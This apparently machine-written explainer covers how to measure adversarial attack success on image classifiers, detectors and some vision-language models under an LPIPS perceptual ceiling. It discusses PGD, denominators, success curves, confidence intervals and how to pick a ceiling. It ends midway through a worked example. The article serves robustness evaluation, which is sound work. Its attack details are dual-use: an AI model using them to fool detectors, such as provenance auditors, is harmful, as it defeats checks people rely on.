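# Measuring attack success under a fixed LPIPS ceiling, and what happens when the ceiling is chosen after a pilot

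## Adversarial images, attack success rates and the LPIPS distance

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output, or an output the attacker chose. Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts pictures into named categories, correctly labels a photograph of a panda. If an attacker changes some of the pixels and the label becomes "ostrich", the attack has succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of photographs on which this works, and evaluators use it to measure how vulnerable a model is.

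The attacker can always raise the attack success rate to 100% by changing the photographs more. With no limit, they can paste an ostrich over the panda, and then "ostrich" is the right answer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use this as a sanity check in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. If an attack without a limit succeeds less than 100% of the time, someone has applied it incorrectly. They also note that an attacker who can change every pixel value by half of its range can turn any picture solid grey, and then any classifier can only guess.

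A success rate means little without a limit on how much the attack can change the image. One option in the guide is to pick a distance, state a threshold, and count every altered image beyond it as a failure. Evaluators often use LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) as the distance. LPIPS compares two images using the internal features of a neural network, and a lower value means the images are more alike. The threshold is then the LPIPS ceiling, written τ.

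The limit also matters in ordinary experiments. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) includes an attack on 50 cases that the model had got right. Raising the allowed pixel change to 8/255 against the same model produced five more successes, an increase of ten percentage points, and the median LPIPS also rose.

### Attacks and pixel budgets

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label in advance and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign that label. They made hard-to-see changes to a set of photographs that AlexNet, an early image classifier, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled every one an ostrich.

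An attack like that one, with a wrong label chosen in advance, is targeted; an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, they can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the same division and explains that white-box attacks are worth studying, despite their strong assumption, because they test a system against the worst case. The usual white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates how to change each pixel to increase the model's error, takes a small step in that direction, moves the image back inside the allowed region if the step went too far, and repeats.

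Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard. One step looks like this:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is its true label, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ enforces the limit. Suppose a pixel value is 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a limit of 8 and a step size of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 108 after four steps. The fifth step would raise it to 110,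 so the projection returns it to 108.

PGD's result can depend on where it starts, so attackers run it from several random points. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

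The limit in the projection is the pixel budget, written ε, which is usually measured with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A common L-infinity budget is 8/255 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which lets each value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range.

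The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of about 12. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L-infinity distance of 1, about 32 times the budget, and an L2 distance of 1.7.

Neither norm reliably measures how different two images look to people. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, practically every value moves from one end of its range to the other. That is as large a change as either norm can measure, but a viewer sees the same stripes. The effect is less extreme in photographs, though a shift still produces large differences wherever there is a sharp edge. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plots both norms as a handwritten digit slides across its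 frame, to show how much pixel values can differ between two images that any person would read as the same digit. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces a similar case with two pairs of images. People would say the pair with a shift is more similar, but the other pair is much closer in L2.

This matters in practice because shifts and rotations do fool models. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried a grid of rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's size, and changed nothing else. When they counted the worst result for each image, a standard classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 76% to 31%. Not all of these attacks were subtle, since a 30-degree tilt is visible, but a small pixel budget generally rules out slight tilts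 as well as large ones.

Conversely, faint noise on a clear, even surface can stay within a pixel budget and still be easy to spot, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) attributes part of the problem to pixel norms weighting all pixels equally, even though some, such as those along edges, matter more to a viewer.

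Researchers use pixel norms partly out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found pixel norms in 27 of them. Half of the 27 used the norms because other papers did, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. A better reason is that pixel norms are exact and quick to compute, and Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. A pixel budget is therefore a sensible setting for an attack, though not necessarily a good measure of how different the result looks.

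### The LPIPS formula

Ideally, an evaluator would limit the difference that a person perceives. Nobody can compute that directly, so *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) limits attacks by LPIPS distance instead, using a slightly simplified version without the fitted weights described below.

LPIPS itself comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Their complaint about L2 was the familiar one, with blur as the example: blurring a picture changes it a lot to the eye and only a little in L2. Other researchers had noticed that the internal features of image classifiers were useful for comparing pictures, although nobody had trained the classifiers for that. Zhang and colleagues built a distance out of those features:

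$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0hw}\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

The calculation goes as follows.

1. Pass the original image $x$ and the altered image $x_0$ through the same pretrained network, such as AlexNet or VGG (a larger classifier), and record the output of several layers. The output of layer $l$ is a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions, with a list of numbers at each position. Each number in the list belongs to one channel, which responds to some kind of visual pattern.
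2. At each position, scale the list of numbers so that its length as a vector is 1. The results are $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}$ for the original and $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{0hw}$ for the altered image. This step throws away the overall strength of the response and keeps the mix of patterns.
3. Subtract one list from the other, multiply each channel's difference by that channel's weight (the symbol $\odot$ means channel by channel), square the results and add them up.
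4. Average over all the positions in the layer, then sum over the layers.

A made-up network with two layers shows the arithmetic. Layer 1 has two positions, layer 2 has one, and each position has two channels.

| Layer and position | Original: raw → scaled | Altered: raw → scaled | Difference | Weights | Sum of weighted squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position A | (3, 4) → (0.6, 0.8) | (4, 3) → (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.2) | (1, 0.5) | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 |
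| Layer 1, position B | (5, 0) → (1, 0) | (10, 0) → (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 0 |
| Layer 2, only position | (0, 2) → (0, 1) | (3, 4) → (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.2) | (0.5, 1) | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 |

Layer 1 contributes the average of 0.05 and 0, which is 0.025. Layer 2 contributes 0.13. The LPIPS distance is 0.155.

The response at position B doubled in strength, but the mix of channels stayed the same, so it adds nothing. Averaging position A's 0.05 with position B's zero gives 0.025. In a real network, an early layer has hundreds or thousands of positions, so a change confined to one small spot can add very little to that layer's term.

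The AlexNet version of LPIPS has 1,152 weights, one per channel across five layers. Zhang and colleagues did not allow negative weights, because a larger difference in a feature should never reduce the distance between two images. About half of the weights ended up at exactly zero, including roughly 80% of those in the first layer. A change that appears only in channels with zero weight does not affect the distance.

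### The human judgements behind the weights

To fit the weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph with two distorted copies of it, and asked which copy was closer to the original. People took about three seconds per answer. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, colour changes, shifts and warps, as well as artefacts from neural networks that restore or recolour images. The full dataset contains about 484,000 judgements from online workers. About 300,000 of these are in the training set, two for each set of patches.

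Fitting LPIPS left the pretrained network fixed and adjusted only the channel weights and a small helper network. The helper took the distance from the original image to each of two copies and predicted which copy people had picked. The fitting favored channel weights that made these predictions more accurate.

They then tested each distance on patches from a separate set of photographs, with five judges per question. A distance's score on a question was the share of judges who gave the same answer, so matching four of the five scored 80%. Guessing would score 50% on average. SSIM, in the table below, is an older formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

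| Basis for choosing the closer patch | Artificial distortions | Outputs of real image-processing algorithms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 79.4% | 64.1% | 69.2% |
| AlexNet features without fitted weights | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| L2 | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |

People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, but a formula can score higher. When judges split four to one, a person who answers in the same proportions agrees with a random judge 68% of the time, while a formula that always picks the majority answer agrees 80% of the time. LPIPS with AlexNet closes about three fifths of the gap between L2 and the human figure. Most of the improvement comes from the network's features, since the fitted weights add only about one point overall. The first column somewhat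 overstates how well LPIPS does, because the weights were trained on the same kinds of distortion. The second column is a fairer test, and LPIPS leads L2 by five points there.

The improvement is real but modest, and none of the distortions in the set was an adversarial attack. Two later studies bear on whether the result carries over to attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues asked online workers how noticeable seven kinds of adversarial change were, and LPIPS correlated well with the answers across all seven. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* tested people on changes near the limit of what they notice. It cautions against using pixel norms to define a "small change", and equally against SSIM and deep-network features, the family LPIPS belongs to. Laidlaw and colleagues' result is the more direct evidence for using LPIPS to compare attacks, because they tested LPIPS itself on adversarial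 images. The caution applies more to treating a particular LPIPS value as "invisible". Ghildyal and Liu (2023) showed in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* that an attacker can also fool LPIPS itself.

The training data could not have supplied such a value. People in the main experiment had to pick one of two distorted copies, even if both looked identical to the original or both looked ruined, and they never had to say whether a distortion was visible. Their answers only rank distortions. If every LPIPS value doubled, the rankings would stay the same and LPIPS would agree with people just as often, but a ceiling of 0.1 would let through fewer images.

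Zhang and colleagues also ran a second experiment that came closer to measuring visibility. People saw two image patches, one after the other, for one second each, and said whether they were the same. The researchers again used the answers to check an ordering, and did not derive a cut-off from them. The pairs with the smallest distances should be the ones that people most often mistake for identical. Methods that did well on the first task also did well on this one, with a correlation of 0.93.

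*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports that capping the change to any single pixel value at 4/255 lowered one attack's median LPIPS by about 68%. The paper describes this as lower measured distortion, "not human imperceptibility".

An evaluator who wants a ceiling therefore has to choose one, and usually also runs a pilot, which is a small first run of the attack on a few images before the main evaluation. Evaluators use it to catch mistakes with little compute and to check the attack settings, for instance by plotting success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, as Carlini and colleagues advise. They can also see which LPIPS values their attack tends to produce.

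## Defining and computing a success rate under an LPIPS ceiling

Once an evaluator has a ceiling τ, every attacked image gets a yes or a no. It gets a yes if the attack reached its goal and the altered image is within τ of the original in LPIPS. The attack success rate under the ceiling, ASR(τ), is the share of yeses:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{goal reached on image } i \ \text{ and } \ d(x_i, x_i') \le \tau\right]$$

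Here $N$ is the number of eligible images, $x_i$ is an original image, $x_i'$ is its altered version, and $d$ is the LPIPS distance. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. An image whose altered version exceeds the ceiling still counts in $N$, as a failure.

The eligible images are usually the ones that the model handles correctly before the attack. Any other image could count as a success even if the attack did nothing. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* reports an attack that tried to make a detector accept 128 AI-generated images as real photographs. The detector accepted 56 of them (43.75%) after the attack, but it had already accepted 11 before. On the 117 images that it had judged correctly, the attack succeeded 45 times (38.46%). In the opposite direction, the attack had one apparent success in 128, but the detector had misjudged that image from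 the start, so the success rate on eligible images was zero.

### Four percentages from the same results

Suppose an evaluator attacks 200 eligible images and gets these results.

| | LPIPS within the ceiling | LPIPS above the ceiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack fools the model | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| Attack fails | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

At least four different success rates come out of this table.

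| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate, with no ceiling | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| ASR(τ) | 45 / 200 | 22.5% |
| Success among outputs within the ceiling | 45 / 60 | 75% |
| Share of successes within the ceiling | 45 / 120 | 37.5% |

Either of the last two could be called a "conditional success rate". Some researchers also call ASR(τ) itself "conditional", meaning only that they excluded images the model got wrong before the attack, so it's safer to check the denominator than to rely on the name.

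The 75% figure is easy to manipulate because its denominator depends on what the attack outputs when it fails. In the example, 15 of the 80 failed outputs lie within the ceiling. If the code were changed to add heavy noise to an image after each failure, those 15 outputs would exceed the ceiling, the denominator would shrink from 60 to 45, and the rate would rise to 100%. If the code instead returned the original image, which has an LPIPS of zero, all 80 failures would lie within the ceiling and the rate would drop to 45 out of 125, or 36%. In all three versions, the attack fools the model on the same 45 images within the ceiling, so ASR(τ) stays at 22.5%.

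This can happen without anyone cheating. Many attacks keep altering an image until the model makes a mistake or the steps run out. Giving such an attack more steps can push images that are hard to attack past the ceiling, which removes them from the denominator. The success rate then rises even if the attack gains no new successes within the ceiling.

The 37.5% figure has a similar weakness. It measures only how subtle the successes are, so an attack that subtly fools the model on one image and fails on the other 199 would score 100%.

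Denominators like these can also be too small to use. In *ARMOR++*, Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) altered images to fool deepfake detectors that the attacker could inspect, then tested the images on a detector that the attacker could not inspect. One of their measures is the success rate on the hidden detector among images that had fooled at least one of the open ones. They left that entry blank for one attack because almost none of its images had fooled an open detector.

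*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of attacks that strip hidden marks from AI-generated images, uses both kinds of denominator. When an attack needs its own filtering step, the final detector test uses only the images that pass the filter, so the test set depends on the attack. The image fidelity check instead counts how many outputs stay within an LPIPS of 0.35 in a fixed sample of 100 per attack, which makes the counts easier to compare.

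### The success curve

An evaluator can find out what a different ceiling would give without running the attack again. For each image, take the attempts that reached the goal, from any starting point, and write down the lowest LPIPS among them, $m_i$. If no attempt succeeded, set $m_i$ to infinity. An image then counts as a success under the ceiling exactly when $m_i \le \tau$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of images with } m_i \le \tau}{N}$$

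ASR(τ) is the cumulative distribution of the $m_i$ values. With five images whose values are 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.30 and infinity, ASR(τ) is 40% at a ceiling of 0.05, 60% at 0.1 and 80% at 0.5. An image that counts as a success at one ceiling also counts at any higher ceiling, so the success curve, which plots ASR(τ) against τ, never falls. It levels off at the raw success rate.

Carlini and colleagues recommend drawing this kind of curve by sorting the adversarial images by distance and sweeping a threshold. They also recommend combining attacks image by image. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and another on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on all of them. So $m_i$ should be the lowest LPIPS over all attacks and all attempts.

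In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use the same construction with pixel norms. They plot the share of images the model still classifies correctly as the allowed change grows, which is roughly one minus the success rate. They point out that an attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that would work, since a better attack might find a smaller one. A measured success curve is therefore a lower bound on the true one for those images.

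Their results also support publishing the whole curve rather than a single point. When they changed the pixel budget from its usual value, the ranking of defences changed a lot. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking. Rankings by ASR(τ) can also flip wherever two success curves cross.

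The curve is guaranteed not to fall as the ceiling rises only if every point on it comes from the same set of attempts. Some evaluators rerun the attack at each limit, and the success rate can then fall when the limit is loosened. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, did this with a cap on the change to any single pixel value. One attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeded on 63.50% of images with no cap and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. The uncapped attack can produce every image that the capped attack can, so a perfect search would do at least as well without the cap. Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to the search, which has limited computing power and behaves differently under different limits. An evaluator who has run an attack at several limits can fix this by pooling all the attempts and taking the lowest successful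 LPIPS for each image.

### Why an average LPIPS is not a substitute

Many papers report a success rate with no LPIPS ceiling, alongside an average LPIPS. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that make a model describe an image as something else. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's attack succeeded 52% of the time, against 36% and 35% for its two closest rivals. A separate table gives its average LPIPS as 0.1965, against 0.2279 and 0.2288. On these averages, the attack is both more successful and less conspicuous, but readers can't calculate from them how often it succeeds with an LPIPS below, say, 0.1.

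Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 60 out of 100 images, and each attack's successes have an average LPIPS of 0.20. All of attack A's successes have an LPIPS of exactly 0.20. Half of attack B's are at 0.02 and half are at 0.38.

| Ceiling | ASR(τ) for attack A | ASR(τ) for attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |

The two attacks have the same success rate and the same average, but B is much better at a ceiling of 0.1 and A is twice as good at 0.25.

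Averaging LPIPS over successes can also make a stronger attack look worse. Suppose one attack succeeds on 40 images, each at an LPIPS of 0.05. Another succeeds on the same 40 images at the same LPIPS, and on 20 harder ones at an LPIPS of 0.20. The second attack's average is 0.10, twice the first's, although its ASR(τ) is at least as high at every ceiling. Shirian and colleagues deal with this by comparing LPIPS only on images where both versions of an attack succeeded. That makes the distances comparable, but it doesn't give a success rate under a ceiling.

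A median is a little more useful, as long as it covers only the successes on eligible images. In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, an attack with a pixel budget of 2/255 succeeded on 45 of 50 eligible images, and the median LPIPS of those successes was 0.0063. The median of 45 values is the 23rd in order, so the attack succeeded on at least 23 of the 50 images at about that distance or less, which puts ASR(0.0063) at about 46% or higher. This gives one point on the curve, but at a ceiling that an evaluator would not have chosen in advance.

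Another approach is to weight each success by how similar the attacked image is to the original. Korgialas and colleagues do this with SSIM, where a higher value means more alike. One of their attacks succeeded on 19.6% of images with an average SSIM of 0.559, and another on 15.1% with an average of 0.904. Weighting reverses the order, with 10.8% for the first and 13.6% for the second. The weighted score penalises heavy changes, but it isn't a proportion of images, and many successes with heavy changes can add up to the same score as a few with slight changes. Korgialas and colleagues describe it as a secondary diagnostic and not a probability.

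### FARE: one attack at seven ceilings

In *FARE*, Yao and Juarez (2026) report enough points on a success curve to show how much the ceiling can matter. FARE is a detector that helps auditors check whether an image came from a certified generator, since a company might pass an audit with one generator and later quietly switch to a cheaper one. It is trained only on the certified generator's images. It splits each new image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, gives each patch a suspicion score, and averages the ten highest scores. Yao and Juarez set the cut-off so that FARE would wrongly flag about 1% of the certified generator's images.

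The attacker is the company, which wants FARE to accept an image from the wrong generator. Yao and Juarez gave the attacker full knowledge of FARE and used PGD to lower the suspicion score. The L-infinity budget was 0.025 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or a little over 6/255. Each run took up to 50 steps of size 0.001 and stopped as soon as FARE accepted the image. They used five random restarts per image and kept the best result.

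An attack counted as a success if FARE accepted the altered image and the image's LPIPS was strictly below 0.05. The LPIPS ceiling was checked only after the attack had run. The success rate was the number of successes divided by the number of images from the wrong generator that FARE had flagged before the attack.

Under that rule the attack almost never worked. Yao and Juarez tested it on four benchmarks:

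- 0.15% success when the company swapped between 12 face generators of different designs.
- 0.07% when it replaced Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, with others from a large pool.
- 0.19% when it swapped one version of Stable Diffusion for another.
- 0.67% when it swapped between variants of StyleGAN, a family of face generators, with different training configurations.

On the StyleGAN benchmark, they also reported the success rate at other ceilings.

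| LPIPS ceiling | Attack success rate | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05% | |
| 0.025 | 0.40% | 8.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.67% | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 5.53% | 8.3 |
| 0.25 | 23.86% | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 58.10% | 2.4 |
| None | 77.64% | 1.3 |

Doubling the ceiling from 0.025 to 0.05 less than doubles the success rate, but doubling it again to 0.1 multiplies the rate by about eight. Fewer than 1% of the attack's successes have an LPIPS below 0.05, and about a quarter have an LPIPS above 0.5.

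The effect on FARE's usefulness is just as large. Before any attack, FARE flags 96.38% of the swapped images on this benchmark. That rate falls to 95.73% when only attacks below an LPIPS of 0.05 count, and would fall to roughly 22% with no ceiling. Depending on the ceiling, the same attack on the same images could support a claim that FARE is nearly immune or that it is badly broken.

Nothing suggests that Yao and Juarez picked 0.05 after seeing these results. They published the rates at all the other ceilings, including the 77.64%, and wrote that the low success rate depends on the perceptual criterion.

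They also tried HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that uses only FARE's decision to accept or reject an image. With the LPIPS ceiling at 0.05, it had no successes at 500 queries per image, and its success rate was 0.05% at 1,000 queries and 0.14% at 5,000.

### A confidence interval at one ceiling

An evaluator usually cares about more images than the ones in the test. If the test images are an independent random sample and the ceiling is fixed, then the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin. A standard choice of interval for the underlying rate is the Wilson interval. With $\hat{p}$ for the measured ASR(τ) and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is:

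$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

For the 45 successes out of 200 in the example above, this gives 17.3% to 28.8% around the measured 22.5%.

$N$ has to be the number of images, not the number of runs. Korgialas and colleagues ran each attack three times on 713 images, counted a success if at least two of the three runs worked, and calculated the Wilson interval with $N = 713$. Their main result, 316 successes, is a rate of 44.3% with an interval of 40.7% to 48.0%. Treating the runs as 2,139 separate trials would have made the interval about 40% narrower, even though the number of images was the same.

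Estimating a very low success rate precisely takes many images. Two successes out of 300 is a rate of 0.67%, the same as FARE's on the StyleGAN benchmark, but the interval runs from 0.2% to 2.4%. With 20 successes out of 3,000, it narrows to between 0.4% and 1.0%. The true rate may be above zero even when no attack succeeds. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* reports 0 successes out of 122, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.4% under an exact one-sided 95% bound.

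Checking whether two attacks' intervals overlap can mislead if both attacks ran on the same images. In *ARMOR++*, the rival attack had an interval of 36.1% to 43.2%, which overlaps with the 40.7% to 48.0% above. But the new attack alone succeeded on 74 images, while the rival alone succeeded on 40. If the two attacks were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about two times in a thousand.

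These intervals account only for the random sampling of images. They don't account for the possibility that a stronger attack would succeed more often. They also hold for a single ceiling τ fixed beforehand, and a band valid for every τ at once has to be wider.

### Choices to state with the number

Two evaluators can use the same formula, attack and ceiling and still get different rates, because the formula leaves several things open.

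The evaluator should first describe the eligible images by reporting the initial number of images, which ones the model got right, and the rule for deciding that. For a detector like FARE, the rule includes the cut-off on the suspicion score, since moving it changes which images FARE flags before the attack.

FARE requires an LPIPS below 0.05, while the formula above also accepts exactly 0.05. The difference rarely matters unless someone rounds the values first. An LPIPS of 0.0504 rounds to 0.05 at two decimal places and passes the formula's rule, even though the real value is over the ceiling.

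Some runs crash, time out or produce an unusable file. If 20 of the 200 runs in the example had crashed and the evaluator had dropped them, the rate would be 45 out of 180, or 25%, instead of 22.5%. Crashes may also be more common on certain kinds of image. The simplest rule is to keep the affected images in $N$ and count them as failures. Rerunning them with the same settings is also fine if the evaluator reports it.

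The success rate also depends on the number of attempts per image and how they are combined. Suppose each run has an independent 30% chance of success on every image. Over three runs, the attack succeeds at least once on about 66% of images, but at least twice on only about 22%. The success curve above requires only one success per image, which suits an attacker who can keep trying. Korgialas and colleagues require at least two, which measures how reliably the attack works.

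Finally, the evaluator should save the altered image, reload it, and measure both success and LPIPS on that file. Attacks calculate with fractional pixel values, while an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. One step of 0.001, the size used in the FARE attack, changes a pixel value by about a quarter of a level, so rounding would erase it if the attack stopped there. An image that fools the model during the attack may no longer do so after saving, and its LPIPS can shift slightly in either direction. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of methods for tracing where images come from, measures success on the final 8-bit image. Some of its attacks use approximate copies of the methods, but it runs the real software to determine whether they succeeded.

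The LPIPS calculation needs the same care, because the value depends on the network and the image size. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* specifies AlexNet, 256 by 256 pixel images, and colour values scaled to the range −1 to 1. The study's detectors receive the images at 512 by 512. Shrinking an image blurs away fine noise, so the LPIPS value may differ between the two sizes.

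## Deciding the ceiling before any attack is run

An evaluator can fix an LPIPS ceiling without knowing the attack's success rate. The ceiling can be based on a study of what people notice, the distances that harmless operations such as compression produce, what the attacker needs to get away with, or earlier papers. None of these gives a single correct value, and two reasonable choices can differ by a factor of ten.

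### Asking people what they notice

Laidlaw and colleagues write $d^*$ for how different two images look to a person, and assume that people cannot tell the images apart when $d^*$ is below a threshold $\epsilon^*$. Their "perceptual threat model" lets the attacker make any change that stays below the threshold. They note that the threshold may differ from image to image. To make the model usable, they replace $d^*$ with LPIPS and $\epsilon^*$ with one number for all images, then check the replacement against human judgements.

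The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw a photograph and an adversarial version of it in random order, for one second each with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same or different. Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The photographs came from ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The study covered seven attacks at three limits each. Two of the attacks, PPGD and LPA, search for an image that the model misclassifies within an LPIPS limit.

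| Attack and its three limits | "Different" at small limit | At medium limit | At large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity: 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2: 600, 1,200 and 2,400 on the same scale | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG compression data | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Small spatial warps | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD: LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
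| LPA: LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Some of these answers are false alarms, because participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs different. If people who notice nothing answer "different" 4.1% of the time, a "different" rate of $p$ means participants noticed a difference about $(p - 0.041)/(1 - 0.041)$ of the time. At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, that is about 5% for PPGD and 24% for LPA.

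Across the attacks and limits, the average LPIPS from AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. But these are group averages, so individual images could still differ widely. At the same limit of 0.5, people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. Part of the reason may be that the limit is only a maximum, and one attack may get closer to it than another.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the medium limits for their main tests on ImageNet-100, which meant an LPIPS limit of 0.5. They also used 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, although the visibility study included none of those images.

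An evaluator can make the step from study to ceiling more explicit by first writing down a rule, such as "at most 15% of answers may be 'different'". For PPGD, the share rises from 9% at 0.5 to 25% at 1, so a straight line puts 15% at about 0.69. For LPA, the share reaches 15% at about 0.27. The same rule and the same participants thus give very different ceilings for the two attacks. The lower ceiling is the safer choice for an attack that nobody has studied yet.

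An evaluator can make the altered images for a visibility study before running the attack being evaluated, by attacking another model on other photographs. The evaluator can also withhold the success rates from whoever picks the ceiling. Laidlaw and colleagues' table lists both visibility and success rates. LPA succeeded 76.5% of the time at a limit of 0.25 and 98.4% at 0.5, so anyone choosing between those limits with the full table would know how the choice affects the result.

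How much people notice also depends on how they view the images. Someone who can put both images side by side and zoom in will notice more than someone who sees each for a second, and people who never see the original will usually notice less.

### Measuring harmless operations

An easier way to set the ceiling is to measure how much ordinary processing changes an image in LPIPS. If a website recompresses every upload and nobody complains, an attack that changes images by no more than that is hard to call conspicuous.

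Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The attack keeps a model's answer the same but changes how confident the model appears, so that a system relying on that confidence accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. The pixel budget was 8/255. For scale, they also measured two harmless operations.

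| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 95, nearly lossless | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| The attack | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop, then resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The crop's distance is about twelve times the compression's. A ceiling based on the compression would be 0.006, one-eleventh of the attack's average distance, while a ceiling based on the crop would be slightly above that average.

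Even then, many individual images could exceed the ceiling. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested four models on three sets of questions, and the largest LPIPS in each of the twelve combinations was between 0.226 and 0.385, or three to five times the crop's average. They used the operations to describe their attack, not to set a ceiling. They make "no claim of invisibility", because some of the changes are perceptible on close inspection.

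The crop also shows why the reference operation should resemble the attack. A slight shift is hard to see but raises LPIPS a fair amount. An attacker with a ceiling of 0.074 could instead add noise or false texture that people notice more easily. Compression is a better reference for attacks that change pixel values, and crops or small rotations for attacks that move image content.

The operation used to set the ceiling also has to actually be harmless. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares an attack with JPEG compression, blur and noise. JPEG compression gave lower LPIPS values "despite introducing significant artifacts". A ceiling based on heavy compression could therefore be low and still allow visible damage.

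An average is also a poor choice of ceiling, because many of the harmless images will exceed it. A high percentile works better. Suppose an evaluator takes 20 photographs, applies the compression that a website uses, and calculates LPIPS between each original and its compressed copy. In order, the distances are:

0.008, 0.011, 0.013, 0.014, 0.016, 0.017, 0.019, 0.020, 0.022, 0.023, 0.025, 0.027, 0.029, 0.031, 0.034, 0.037, 0.041, 0.046, 0.058, 0.092

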